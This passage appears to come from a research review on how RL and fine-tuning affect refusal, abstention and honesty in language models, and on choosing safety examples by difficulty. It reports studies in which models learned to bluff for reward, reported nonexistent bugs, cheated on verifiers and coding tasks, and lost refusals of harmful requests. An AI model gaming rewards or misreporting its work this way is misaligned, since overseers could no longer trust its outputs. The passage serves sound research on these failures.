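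SFT and RL also improved the model by very different amounts. SFT raised the 32-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score by at least 10 points, while RL raised it by 0.6. Cho and colleagues say they trained on GSM8K in their own RL runs, and this model already solved 95.5% of the GSM8K test problems. For most training problems, the model's sampled answers were probably all correct, which left little to learn from. Refusal may have survived partly because RL changed the model so little.

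Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for refusal to survive. They treat a model as first choosing a line of reasoning $r$, which fixes the chance $g(r)$ that the answer succeeds and the chance $s(r)$ that it is safe. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal RL model multiplies the probability of each line by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Its expected safety then changes by

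$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where both quantities refer to the starting model. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. If they are not, the change is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ measures how far the ideal model's choices have moved from the starting model's.

This limit means little when the penalty is weak, and Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to only 0.001 for their larger model. At that strength, the ideal model almost always succeeds if it can. If each line of reasoning either always or never succeeds, and the starting pass rate is $p$, the limit is about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 0.33 for a pass rate of 0.9 and 1 for 0.5. Safety is a probability, so a limit of 1 rules nothing out. The argument also treats each prompt separately, but the main concern is that training on mathematics will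 change parameters that affect replies to harmful requests.

In further comparisons, Cho and colleagues varied the RL algorithm, the model's size and the training task, and found only slight differences in the average harm score. They did not vary the difficulty of the problems. In their safety tests, they added "Let's think step by step" to each request instead of using the usual chat format, and a different template changed the scores.

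### Abstention after RL on mathematics

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. They used PPO, which compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average. Problems with predictable outcomes should still contribute little to training. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. A right answer received a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention received 0.

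The researchers tested abstention on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 mathematics word problems, 1,032 factual questions, and 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had altered, for example by deleting a necessary number. Abstention fell in all four models after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on the word problems fell from 30% to 8%. In some cases the relative fall exceeded 80%.

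Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which the model earned a reward only if it abstained. The table shows results for ordinary RL and for this mixture, in per cent. AMC23 is a set of 40 competition problems.

| Model | Abstention, word problems: ordinary / mixture | Abstention, factual questions: ordinary / mixture | GSM8K accuracy: ordinary / mixture | AMC23 accuracy: ordinary / mixture |
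|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 / 81 | 1 / 94 | 90 / 88 | 55 / 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 / 85 | 9 / 99 | 90 / 85 | 57 / 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 / 79 | 1 / 70 | 83 / 79 | 15 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 / 4 | 16 / 35 | 80 / 80 | 57 / 47 |

The mixture worked well in three models. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, abstained reliably only when at least 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. On most tests, the mixture lowered accuracy by no more than 5 points, but the Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on AMC23. Raising the share of unanswerable problems to 50% lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from about 55% to 45%.

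The factual results may overstate the improvement, because that test contained no answerable questions, so a model that abstained every time would have scored 100%. On mathematics, the accuracy scores show that the models did not abstain indiscriminately. About 13% of the problems o3-mini altered failed a manual check, so the training probably also rewarded some unjustified abstention.

### Why refusal can survive when abstention does not

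Both studies trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, but the model kept most of its refusals in one and lost most of its abstentions in the other. The algorithms and problems differed, but the rewards offer a simple explanation. Neither training set was meant to include harmful requests, so training never directly rewarded the model for answering one. But on every mathematics problem, the model could either attempt an answer or abstain. An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ earns an average reward of $p$, while abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better even with a 1% chance of success.

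Medium problems may do most of the damage here. If the model attempts an answer a share $q$ of the time and otherwise abstains, its expected reward is $qp$. The slope of that reward with respect to the logit of $q$ is

$$q(1-q)\,p.$$

This is zero for problems the model never solves and for those on which it never abstains. The model therefore unlearns abstention on problems where it sometimes abstains and sometimes succeeds, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

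Penalising wrong answers gives the model a reason to abstain. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$, attempting a problem is worthwhile only when the probability $p$ of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 1, that threshold is one half. Rewarding abstention has a similar effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds a reward for explaining what information is missing from an unanswerable question.

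The right size for a reward for abstaining depends on how often the model succeeds. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a fixed reward of 0.05 led models that search for information to abstain 99.9% of the time when RL started from scratch. The untrained models probably succeeded so rarely that even this small, certain reward was worth more than trying to answer.

Changing the reward can greatly affect other safety behaviour too. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model had to complete tasks without exceeding its permissions. It succeeded in 72.9% of attempts before RL, 25.0% after RL that rewarded only completing the task, and 91.7% after RL that also penalised violations. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) rewarded safety directly, and their seven-billion-parameter reasoning model became safer and slightly better at competition mathematics.

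### Other differences between RL and SFT

The fact that refusal survives RL does not show that medium problems are safe, because RL also trains on the model's own answers and often uses a KL penalty, either of which could protect refusal. Chen and colleagues mainly credit the model's own answers. They illustrate the effect with a toy model made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. When training had raised the overlap with the new task by 0.9, an SFT-like method had lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old knowledge, while an RL-like method had lost almost none because it moved only the curve for the new task. In a version with only one curve, the RL-like method lost slightly more than the SFT-like method, 0.70 against 0.64. RL is therefore not safer in every case, and its advantage in the two-curve model has nothing to do with difficulty.

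### Difficulty and honesty within RL

An experiment that compares easier and harder tasks under the same RL method avoids these problems. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), which studies when RL teaches a model to bluff, comes closest to this. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model was given a set of facts and rules and asked whether a particular conclusion followed. In the runs below, answering yes earned 0.6, even without a valid proof. Answering no earned 0.83, but only if the model also correctly listed everything that did follow. When the conclusion did not follow, the model could therefore bluff by answering yes and be sure of a reward, while the honest answer earned something only if the list was correct.

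The table shows how often the model gave the honest answer after 100 training steps. Harder problems required three levels of reasoning instead of two. Each percentage in the last column comes from a separate run.

| Task | Correct lists before this training | Average reward for an honest attempt | Honest answers after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 77% | 0.64 | 94%, 96% |
| Three levels | 66% | 0.55 | 36%, 37%, 22% |
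| Three levels, after extra practice | 77% | 0.64 | 88%, 91%, 83% |

The model stayed honest when an honest attempt earned more reward on average than a bluff. Extra practice on the harder task, with rewards only for answers that passed a check, made up most of the difference. The practice may have helped in other ways, but the results suggest that the model's success rate mattered more than the number of reasoning levels. With fixed rewards, easier tasks were better for honesty, and there was no sign that medium ones had an advantage.

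A model that starts just below the threshold can still recover if it improves quickly enough. Bottman and Oblomkov compared nine such runs with nine in which the honest answer earned its reward at random, with the same average reward at the start. Five of the checked runs stayed honest or became honest again, while all nine random ones collapsed into bluffing. In the collapsed models from the two-level task, a classifier fitted before RL could still distinguish the two kinds of problem from the models' internal states, though their answers no longer reflected the difference. Similarly, fine-tuned models can detect a harmful request and still answer it.

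Larger rewards for honest answers helped only up to a point. In a version with computer programs, the model earned a guaranteed reward for calling a program correct and a larger one for proving that it contained a bug. When an honest attempt at finding a bug earned three times as much on average as a bluff, two models began to report nonexistent bugs. The share of correct programs they called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. All the models in these experiments had fewer than four billion parameters, and most conditions near the thresholds had only one or two runs.

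### Hard problems and cheating

No known RL experiment varies problem difficulty and measures refusal of harmful requests, but several studies link difficulty to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without properly doing the task. Reward hacking matters for honesty because a model that cannot solve a problem could admit that instead of cheating.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports RL runs on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems, with difficulty judged from eight sampled answers. Medium problems improved accuracy most and hard ones least, and training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset. In runs on a single problem, some hard problems reduced accuracy below its starting level. In a comparison of one problem from each group, the hard one produced much more KL divergence.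 Lu and colleagues similarly found that dropping hard examples helped in SFT.

On some of the harmful problems, the model earned reward for lucky guesses. It answered one geometry problem with only the number 40, which was correct, and got the full reward without any reasoning. GRPO reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare. A single right answer among eight gets a weight of 2.6, whereas each right answer gets a weight of 1 if half of the eight are right. Training on hard problems could therefore encourage confident guessing, although the study measured only mathematics.

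Harder problems can also cause forgetting within mathematics. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that models trained by RL on hard problems gradually forgot how to solve easier ones, even as they improved on problems the starting model had never solved.

Models that have finished training tend to cheat more on harder tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, with opportunities to cheat in each. Cheating increased with difficulty for most models and games. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that models took shortcuts mostly on medium and hard logic problems, and that OLMo-3.1 began to take them after extended RL. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), by contrast, models cheated less on a harder set of programming problems, apparently because successful cheating was also harder there. During RL, however, cheating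 began when honest performance stopped improving or fell.

An internal signal that a task is going badly may be part of the cause of cheating. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies such a signal, which rose before a model cheated. Slightly weakening the signal cut the cheating rate from 97% to 39%, and the model spent longer trying honest fixes. Suppressing it more strongly also stopped the cheating, but only because the model no longer detected its own failures. In another model, GPT-OSS, the signal identified failing runs but not which of them led to cheating.

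Models may be more likely to cheat on tasks they can sometimes solve than on impossible ones. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight programming models on twenty tasks and used the variation in each task's rewards as a sign of difficulty. With right-or-wrong rewards, this variation is greatest for tasks that a model solves about half the time. More models tended to cheat on tasks with more variation, and the two tasks on which no model cheated were among those with the least. Twenty tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but in this sample the tasks from which models can learn most through RL were also among those where they were most likely to cheat.

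## Which safety examples are forgotten and which are worth rehearsing

Developers can also protect refusal by mixing old safety examples into the new training data, a technique known as rehearsal or replay. If difficulty predicts which old examples a model will forget, it could help developers decide which ones to rehearse. In image classification, rehearsing examples of middling difficulty works best. For refusal, the evidence favours rehearsing prompts that the model still answers when it should decline, but no known study has tested prompts of middling difficulty separately.

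### Images that a network learns late

Hacohen and Tuytelaars split CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into two tasks of 50 classes. They trained ten networks on the first task for 100 epochs and then on the second for another 100, without rehearsal. The networks mostly remembered photographs they had learned early in the first task, but often forgot those they had learned late as soon as the second task began. The correlation between learning speed and the share of networks that remembered a photograph was 0.995.

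This figure overstates how well learning speed predicts whether a network will remember a single photograph. Hacohen and Tuytelaars grouped photographs by the share of networks that remembered them, then averaged the learning speeds within each group, which removes most of the scatter. They also counted a photograph as remembered only if the network classified it correctly after each task. A photograph that a network never learned has a low learning speed and cannot count as remembered, so part of the correlation follows from the definitions.

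They turned the pattern into a rule for rehearsal, which they call Goldilocks:

1. During the first task, record each example's learning speed, the share of epochs after which the network gets it right.
2. Discard a chosen percentage of the fastest-learned examples and of the slowest-learned ones.
3. Draw the rehearsal set at random from the rest, and alternate batches of it with batches of new data.

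For example, a researcher with 25,000 photographs might discard the 20% the network learned fastest and the 20% it learned slowest, then draw 1,000 for rehearsal from the remaining 15,000. The network would probably remember the first group without rehearsal and forget the second even with it, so both would waste space in the rehearsal set.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over both tasks, when the rehearsal set was 4% or 40% of the old data.

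| How the rehearsal set was chosen | CIFAR-10: 4% / 40% | CIFAR-100: 4% / 40% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 87.67 / 95.03 | 69.03 / 79.24 |
| Most typical of each class | 88.41 / 94.53 | 71.07 / 78.97 |
| By differences between gradients | 85.28 / 95.55 | 64.15 / 80.11 |
| Goldilocks | 88.99 / 96.03 | 71.53 / 80.62 |

Goldilocks did best in every column, but beat the best alternative by only about half a point. Typical examples, which networks tend to learn early, worked well in small rehearsal sets, while the gradient method, which favours late-learned examples, worked well in large ones. Hacohen and Tuytelaars likewise found that a small set should lean towards easier examples. Liu and colleagues found that the best difficulty for learning a new task also rises with dataset size.

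The best mix for the first task hardly changed when the second task used different classes, involved predicting how far a picture had been rotated, or had random labels. This would be useful for a company that releases a chat model, because it cannot know what data its customers will train on.

These results are the most direct support for middling difficulty, but they concern which old examples to rehearse. They don't show that new data of middling difficulty does less damage. The rule, like data maps, is hard to apply to chat models, which are often trained for too few epochs.

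### Difficult examples, bad labels and old text

Networks can retain difficult examples. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained networks on one half of a dataset and then on the other. A first-half example's second-split forgetting time is the epoch of the second stage after which the network never classifies it correctly again. In a mixture of handwritten digits and photographs, the networks learned many photographs as slowly as they learned mislabelled examples. During the second stage, they quickly forgot the mislabelled examples but retained most of the correctly labelled photographs.

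Both halves came from the same source, so the second stage trained the network further on the same task. Training a chat model on unrelated data is closer to what Hacohen and Tuytelaars studied. But rehearsing whatever a model forgets first could still reinforce errors. Maini and colleagues list ten film-review sentences that a language model forgot early, and all ten were mislabelled, including "Lacks depth", which was labelled positive.

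Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, tested rehearsal in language models. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo, a family of models with public training data, on up to 85 separate tasks. They then measured how much less predictable each of about 140,000 older documents had become. If $z_{ij}$ is the forgetting of document $j$ after training on task $i$, the simplest description is

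$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i \beta_j,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the damage a task does in general and $\beta_j$ is the fragility of a document. This explained more than half of the variation in the OLMo models, so some documents were fragile whatever the new task was. The pattern was less regular in newer and more capable models.

Jin and Ren then rehearsed older documents during fine-tuning. Choosing documents with perplexity near the median reduced forgetting no more than choosing at random. Favouring the documents they predicted the model would forget most reduced forgetting, and with their best prediction method the improvement was statistically significant in most settings. This is evidence against rehearsing examples of middling difficulty, though median perplexity may be a poor stand-in for middling learning speed. The older documents were general text and instructions, and Jin and Ren did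 not test refusal separately.

### Safety examples that models repeatedly lose

Some safety examples are more fragile than others too. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, taught a seven-billion-parameter Llama model to respond safely and then fine-tuned it on other data. They repeatedly checked its replies to the original safety prompts. For each example, they counted the checks at which the reply was harmful although it had been safe before fine-tuning:

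$$\text{ForgotNum}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[h_i^t > h_i^0\right].$$

Here $h_i^t$ is 1 if the reply to example $i$ is harmful at check $t$ and 0 if it is safe. If a reply becomes harmful at the second of five checks and stays harmful, the count is 4, although the model has forgotten the example only once. An example is "vulnerable" if its count is above zero.

Many of the same examples were vulnerable whether the later task used film reviews, news articles or school mathematics. Harmful examples made up a tenth of each of these datasets, which could have caused some of the overlap, but the model also forgot many of the same examples when it trained on harmless film reviews alone. Chen and colleagues found that small changes to the parameters affected vulnerable examples more than others. They did not measure how hard the examples had been to learn, so the vulnerable examples may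 not have been the difficult ones.

Their remedy changes how a developer first teaches safety. Because the customer's data is unknown at that point, they find the vulnerable examples with a trial run on Alpaca mixed with 10% harmful data. They then train the model on the vulnerable and other examples as two groups. At each step, the algorithm draws one group at random and minimises

$$f_i = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon_i),$$

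where $\ell_i$ is the group's loss and $\epsilon_i$ is a small parameter change chosen to increase that loss as much as possible. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns the safe replies and then learns to keep them when its parameters shift. After each step, the algorithm adjusts the chance of drawing each group so that the group with the higher $f_i$ comes up more often.

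The next table shows the percentage of harmful replies after later training on film reviews with 10% harmful examples.

| Safety training | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 32.87 |
| New method, other examples only | 33.98 |
| New method, vulnerable examples only | 29.26 |
| New method, no groups | 26.42 |
| New method, both groups balanced | 20.00 |

The version without groups achieved about half the improvement, so the training against parameter changes matters about as much as the grouping. Vulnerable examples were more useful than the others, but training on them alone was much worse than balancing the two groups. With entirely harmless film reviews as the training data, the full method lowered the rate of harmful replies from 23.11% to 12.35%. Chen and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from the model refusing requests more indiscriminately.

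The groups found with Llama also worked for Qwen2.5-7B, where harmful replies after five epochs fell from 33.07% to 22.11%. How easily a safety example is forgotten therefore seems to depend partly on the example itself.

The new data can still affect which examples a model forgets. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2023), models trained first on a mixture of unsafe, safe and unrelated examples and then on safe ones. LLaMA-7B forgot the unsafe examples much faster than the rest, but the smallest model did not. The difference also disappeared when the safe examples concerned another type of harm, such as toxicity instead of bias. Forgetting was evidently fastest where the new data contradicted the old, so a list of easily forgotten examples may not apply to every later dataset.

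### Rehearsing prompts that the model fails on

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of safety examples for rehearsal. They gave three chat models harmful prompts from Aegis, a public safety dataset, and separated the prompts each model refused from those it answered harmfully. They paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, so differences in the target answers could not affect the result. In all three models, fine-tuning on the prompts the model had answered harmfully led to lower harmful compliance than fine-tuning on those it had refused.

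Zhang and colleagues then developed a finer measure based on the models' internal states. They averaged the states for 100 refusals to get a refusal centre $C_r$, and those for 100 harmful answers to get a compliance centre $C_c$. At layer $l$, a prompt and answer $d$ with internal state $h^l(d)$ score

$$s^l(d) = \cos\left(h^l(d), C_r^l\right) - \cos\left(h^l(d), C_c^l\right).$$

DataRx averages the score over all layers and subtracts the score of the model's own reply from that of the dataset's answer. It then rehearses the examples with the largest gaps. For a prompt asking how to deface Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's partly harmful reply scored −0.10, a gap of 0.24.

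They trained each model on seven tasks, including mathematics, medicine and programming, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table shows average harmful compliance as a percentage. The "refusals by category" method uses refusals of harmful prompts, spread evenly across types of harm.

| Added safety examples | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24 | 19.06 | 78.75 |
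| BeaverTails, random | 59.23 | 50.08 | 88.31 |
| BeaverTails, refusals by category | 27.89 | 22.65 | 71.72 |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.70 | 12.29 | 62.43 |
| Aegis, random | 7.50 | 13.77 | 37.77 |
| Aegis, refusals by category | 6.04 | 5.65 | 32.90 |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.31 | 4.64 | 29.96 |

For Llama 3 with the BeaverTails dataset, DataRx reduced harmful compliance by 6.5 points compared with adding no safety examples, while adding random examples increased it substantially. Much of DataRx's apparent 45-point advantage over random choice probably comes from removing bad examples. Some BeaverTails answers are unsafe, such as an attempt to help a user slip an insect into someone's food, and DataRx gives such answers low scores. With the cleaner Aegis data, its lead over refusals by category was only 1 to 3 points.

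Using the model's own failures to rank examples does seem to help. In a separate test with 100 selected examples, Llama 3's harmful compliance was 6.74% when BeaverTails was ranked by the dataset's answers alone and 3.22% when it was ranked by the gap. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower harmful compliance usually came with more over-refusal.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) introduced the category method, which they call behaviour-aware sampling, in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They divided safety examples into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the reply refused it. For each type, they trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 safety examples of that type. Refusals of harmful requests protected safety behaviour best.

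Spreading those refusals over types of harm helped further. With 150 added examples, harmful compliance on a test with disguised requests was 20.4%, compared with 27.4% when the examples were chosen at random. The number of examples mattered more than how they were chosen. Going from 50 to 1,000 random examples lowered harmful compliance from 50.7% to 7.1%, and with 1,000 examples the better selection lowered it by less than one further percentage point. Pham and colleagues did not measure difficulty.

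### Keeping old refusals or teaching new ones

Rehearsing a prompt that the model already refuses can preserve that habit, whereas rehearsing one it fails on teaches something new. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, show that the training method can make this distinction less clear. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another. Each stage mixed 5,000 task examples with the same 500 rehearsal prompts: 350 harmful prompts that the original model refused and 150 harmless prompts that it answered.

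They compared ordinary SFT on these prompts, using answers from a public dataset, with training the model to match the original model's token scores (logits) on the same text. The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders. The over-refusal figures come from a particularly hard set of harmless prompts.

| Rehearsal | Mistral: harmful compliance / over-refusal | Llama 3: harmful compliance / over-refusal |
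|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1 / 13.0 | 5.8 / 72.4 |
| None | 69.6 / 3.9 | 38.3 / 11.1 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 / 66.4 | 1.2 / 77.2 |
| Matching the original model | 46.7 / 18.1 | 4.9 / 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 / 60.5 | 1.4 / 72.3 |

Matching kept both models close to their original behaviour, including its faults. Rehearsing with supplied answers made Mistral refuse nearly all harmful prompts, although it had already refused every harmful prompt in the rehearsal set. Rehearsing such easy prompts can therefore teach a model to refuse much more widely. However, Mistral also refused two thirds of the harmless test prompts. Scores on the new tasks would not have revealed this problem, because they were similar with every method.

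The matching method comes from research on continual learning, which studies how a model can learn tasks in sequence without losing earlier ones. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) applied several such methods to a Llama 2 model they had trained to be safe. After ordinary training on GSM8K, the model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests. When training included matching on 250 safety examples, a method known as Dark Experience Replay, the model complied with 0.5%, and its mathematics score was 22.0%, compared with 24.8% after ordinary training. Penalising changes to parameters important for safety, without rehearsal, left harmful compliance at 44.8%.

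Alssum and colleagues did not select their safety examples by difficulty, and their results leave little room for selection to reduce harmful compliance further. In a harsher test, where a tenth of the new data was harmful, rehearsing 250 examples held harmful compliance to 2.3%, and rehearsing only 50 held it to 3.5%. Over-refusal in that test was 14.4% with 250 examples, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training, so choosing examples carefully might do more to limit over-refusal.

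### Whether the two rules conflict

Goldilocks discards the examples a network learns last, including those it never gets right. DataRx looks for prompts that a model gets wrong. The two rules serve different purposes, although they seem opposed. Goldilocks is meant to preserve as much old accuracy as possible with a limited rehearsal set, whereas DataRx can succeed by teaching the model to refuse prompts it never refused before.

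The tasks also differ in how much learning one example helps with others. Learning to classify an odd photograph of a truck may teach a network little about other photographs, but a refusal is nearly the same answer for every harmful request, so learning to refuse one difficult request could help with many others. Harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse also produce larger SFT updates from the start, whereas prompts it confidently refuses have little effect until those refusals start to weaken.

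DataRx's two groups cannot show whether prompts of middling difficulty are the best to rehearse, because the failed group may contain many of them. A prompt that a model refuses half the time would count as failed or refused depending on which reply Zhang and colleagues happened to collect. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 originally complied with only about one in ten prompts on one of the harmful-request tests, so many of their failures may have been borderline cases. Mistral complied with 65.5% of the same prompts, so its failed group probably contained many that it almost never refused. Failed prompts worked better than refused ones for Mistral too, which suggests that the advantage doesn't depend entirely on borderline cases.

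*DT-Guard* (2026) sorts examples into three groups to train a classifier that detects unsafe text. The classifier judges each example three times. Training then skips the examples it always gets right and uses written reasoning to reteach those it always gets wrong. Examples with mixed results, which are the ones of middling difficulty, become pairs of better and worse answers for the model to compare. This approach may not carry over to teaching a chat model to refuse, since a classifier only labels text.

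A fair test for refusal would sample many replies to each harmful prompt, then sort the prompts into those the model always, sometimes and never refuses. Each group would need the same number of prompts, the same refusal text and a similar mix of harms. The test would also need to measure over-refusal.

None of these rehearsal studies tested abstention, so their results may not apply to it. Unlike a refusal, an "I don't know" can become wrong as the model learns more. A developer who rehearses old abstentions would first have to check that the model still can't answer those questions correctly.

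## Choosing and ordering examples by difficulty when safety is taught

Rehearsal protects refusals that a model has already learned. Difficulty can also matter earlier, when developers first teach a model to refuse and must choose and order the safety examples. Recent studies seem to contradict each other. One drops the hardest examples, another trains on them, and a third favours the middle. Much of the conflict arises because the studies define "hard" differently, so examples that are hard in one would count as medium or even easy in another. The studies of safety training made models safer, but did not test whether this lasted after further training on something else.

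### Curricula and self-paced learning

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues named the field in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). They trained models on simple examples first and more complex ones later, and reported significantly better results on new data. They suggested that a good order speeds up training and can also lead to a better final solution.

A curriculum needs someone to decide in advance which examples are easy. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, let the model decide during training. Their method chooses the parameters $w$ together with a switch $v_i$ for each example, which is 1 if the example is included and 0 if it is not:

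$$\min_{w,\;v_i \in \{0,1\}} \; r(w) + \sum_i v_i\,\ell_i(w) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i v_i.$$

Here $\ell_i(w)$ is the example's loss, and $r(w)$ is a penalty that discourages extreme parameters. Including an example adds its loss to the total but also subtracts $1/K$, so the method includes only examples with a loss below $1/K$. Training starts with a large $K$, which admits only the easiest examples, and then lowers it until every example is included. With the loss used for language models, a threshold of $1/K = 0.5$ would admit single-token answers with a probability above 0.61, and a threshold of 3 would admit those above 0.05.

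The method beat the standard training method for the same kind of model on four tasks, including locating objects in pictures and recognising handwritten digits. It resembles the easy-sample weighting of Sanyal and colleagues, except that their weights depend on the starting model and never change. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* (2015) points out that a fixed curriculum does not adjust to the learner's progress, while self-paced learning cannot use what people already know about the examples and is prone to overfitting.

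Later tests were less encouraging. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) trained more than 25,000 image models on four datasets with many different orders. Ordering did not help in standard training, but going from easy to hard helped when training time was short or some labels were wrong. Toneva and colleagues found that wrong labels are common among hard examples, which may explain the second case, since an easy-to-hard order would delay the errors. All this early work measured how well a model learns a new task, so it does not show whether a curriculum helps a model keep an old one.

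### Preference pairs beyond a model's capacity

Much safety training now uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs directly. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(M), \qquad M = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right],$$

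where $\sigma(M) = 1/(1+e^{-M})$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so $M$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The strength of the push on $M$ is $1-\sigma(M)$. It is one half at the start, shrinks as the model learns a pair, and grows towards 1 if the model moves the wrong way. As in SFT, the pairs a model gets most wrong therefore push it hardest.

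Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, asked whether those pairs are worth including. They first checked that difficulty is a stable property, and found that the order in which models learned to rank the answers in 300 test pairs was much the same across 40 training runs with four models and varying training data. Following every pair through training takes a lot of computation, so they used a score that takes less, the validation loss. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and measured each model's DPO loss on the half it had not seen. They did this three times and averaged the results. A score above 0.69 means that learning from the other pairs tended to move the model towards the rejected answer. The scores correlated with the order of learning at about 0.93.

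They then trained four models of seven to nine billion parameters on two general preference datasets. Models trained on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs did better than models trained on all of them. Adding the difficult pairs lowered the models' win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by an average of 9.4 percentage points. Almost all the benefit came from leaving those pairs out, since the easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled.

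Gao and colleagues tested three other explanations with one model, Mistral-7B, and the cleaner of the two datasets:

- **Label errors.** They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still dropped.
- **A shift between kinds of data.** Hard pairs might differ so much from easy ones that the model forgets what it has just learned. Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch did not help.
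- **The learning rate.** Neither raising nor lowering it removed the drop or delayed it.

The label test cannot rule out a harmful minority of errors, because swapping every hard pair would help only if most of their labels were wrong. Gao and colleagues ran a more convincing test on the other dataset, which is known to contain errors, by swapping only the pairs that a separate scoring model disagreed with. This raised Mistral-7B's win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 15.1% to 15.4%, while training on the easiest half raised it to 27.1%. For Llama 3 8B, swapping raised the win rate from 18.2% to 19.1%, while training on the easiest half raised it to 24.9%.

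Their explanation is that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. In experiments with Qwen2.5, the best share of the data to keep rose from the easiest 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to the easiest 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Keeping too few pairs also hurt, because only the simplest were left. A ranking made by a 3-billion-parameter model helped somewhat in training a 7-billion-parameter one, but less than the larger model's own ranking.

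The tests measured helpfulness in general conversation and did not include harmful requests. The results support dropping the hardest data, as Lu and colleagues' image experiments did, but not the easiest. Training on the selected data also tended to make answers longer, which can raise a judge's scores without making the answers better.

### Teaching refusal from easy to hard

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, applied a curriculum to refusal. Their method, Staged-Competence, uses DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. To score a pair, they take the untrained model's own answer $\hat{y}$ to the prompt and compare its meaning with both answers in the pair:

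$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-}).$$

Each $e$ is a list of numbers that a small language model produces to represent a text's meaning. If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.3 to the unsafe one, the margin $m$ is 0.5 and the pair is easy. A negative margin means the model's answer is closer to the unsafe answer.

The method sorts the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest and divides them into three equal groups, which it uses in three stages. Within each stage, the model starts with the easiest pairs, and the pool of available pairs grows. After $t$ of $T$ steps, the available share is

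$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}, \qquad c_0 = 0.01.$$

Half the group is available after a quarter of the steps. At the end of each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference model. This resets $M$ to 0 for every pair, so the pushes become strong again and training no longer holds the model near its original state.

The growing pool changes how often the model sees each pair as well as when it first sees it. Let $d$ be a pair's place in the ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair becomes available when $t/T$ reaches about $d^2$. If the algorithm draws evenly from the available pairs, the pair's expected number of appearances, relative to the average, is

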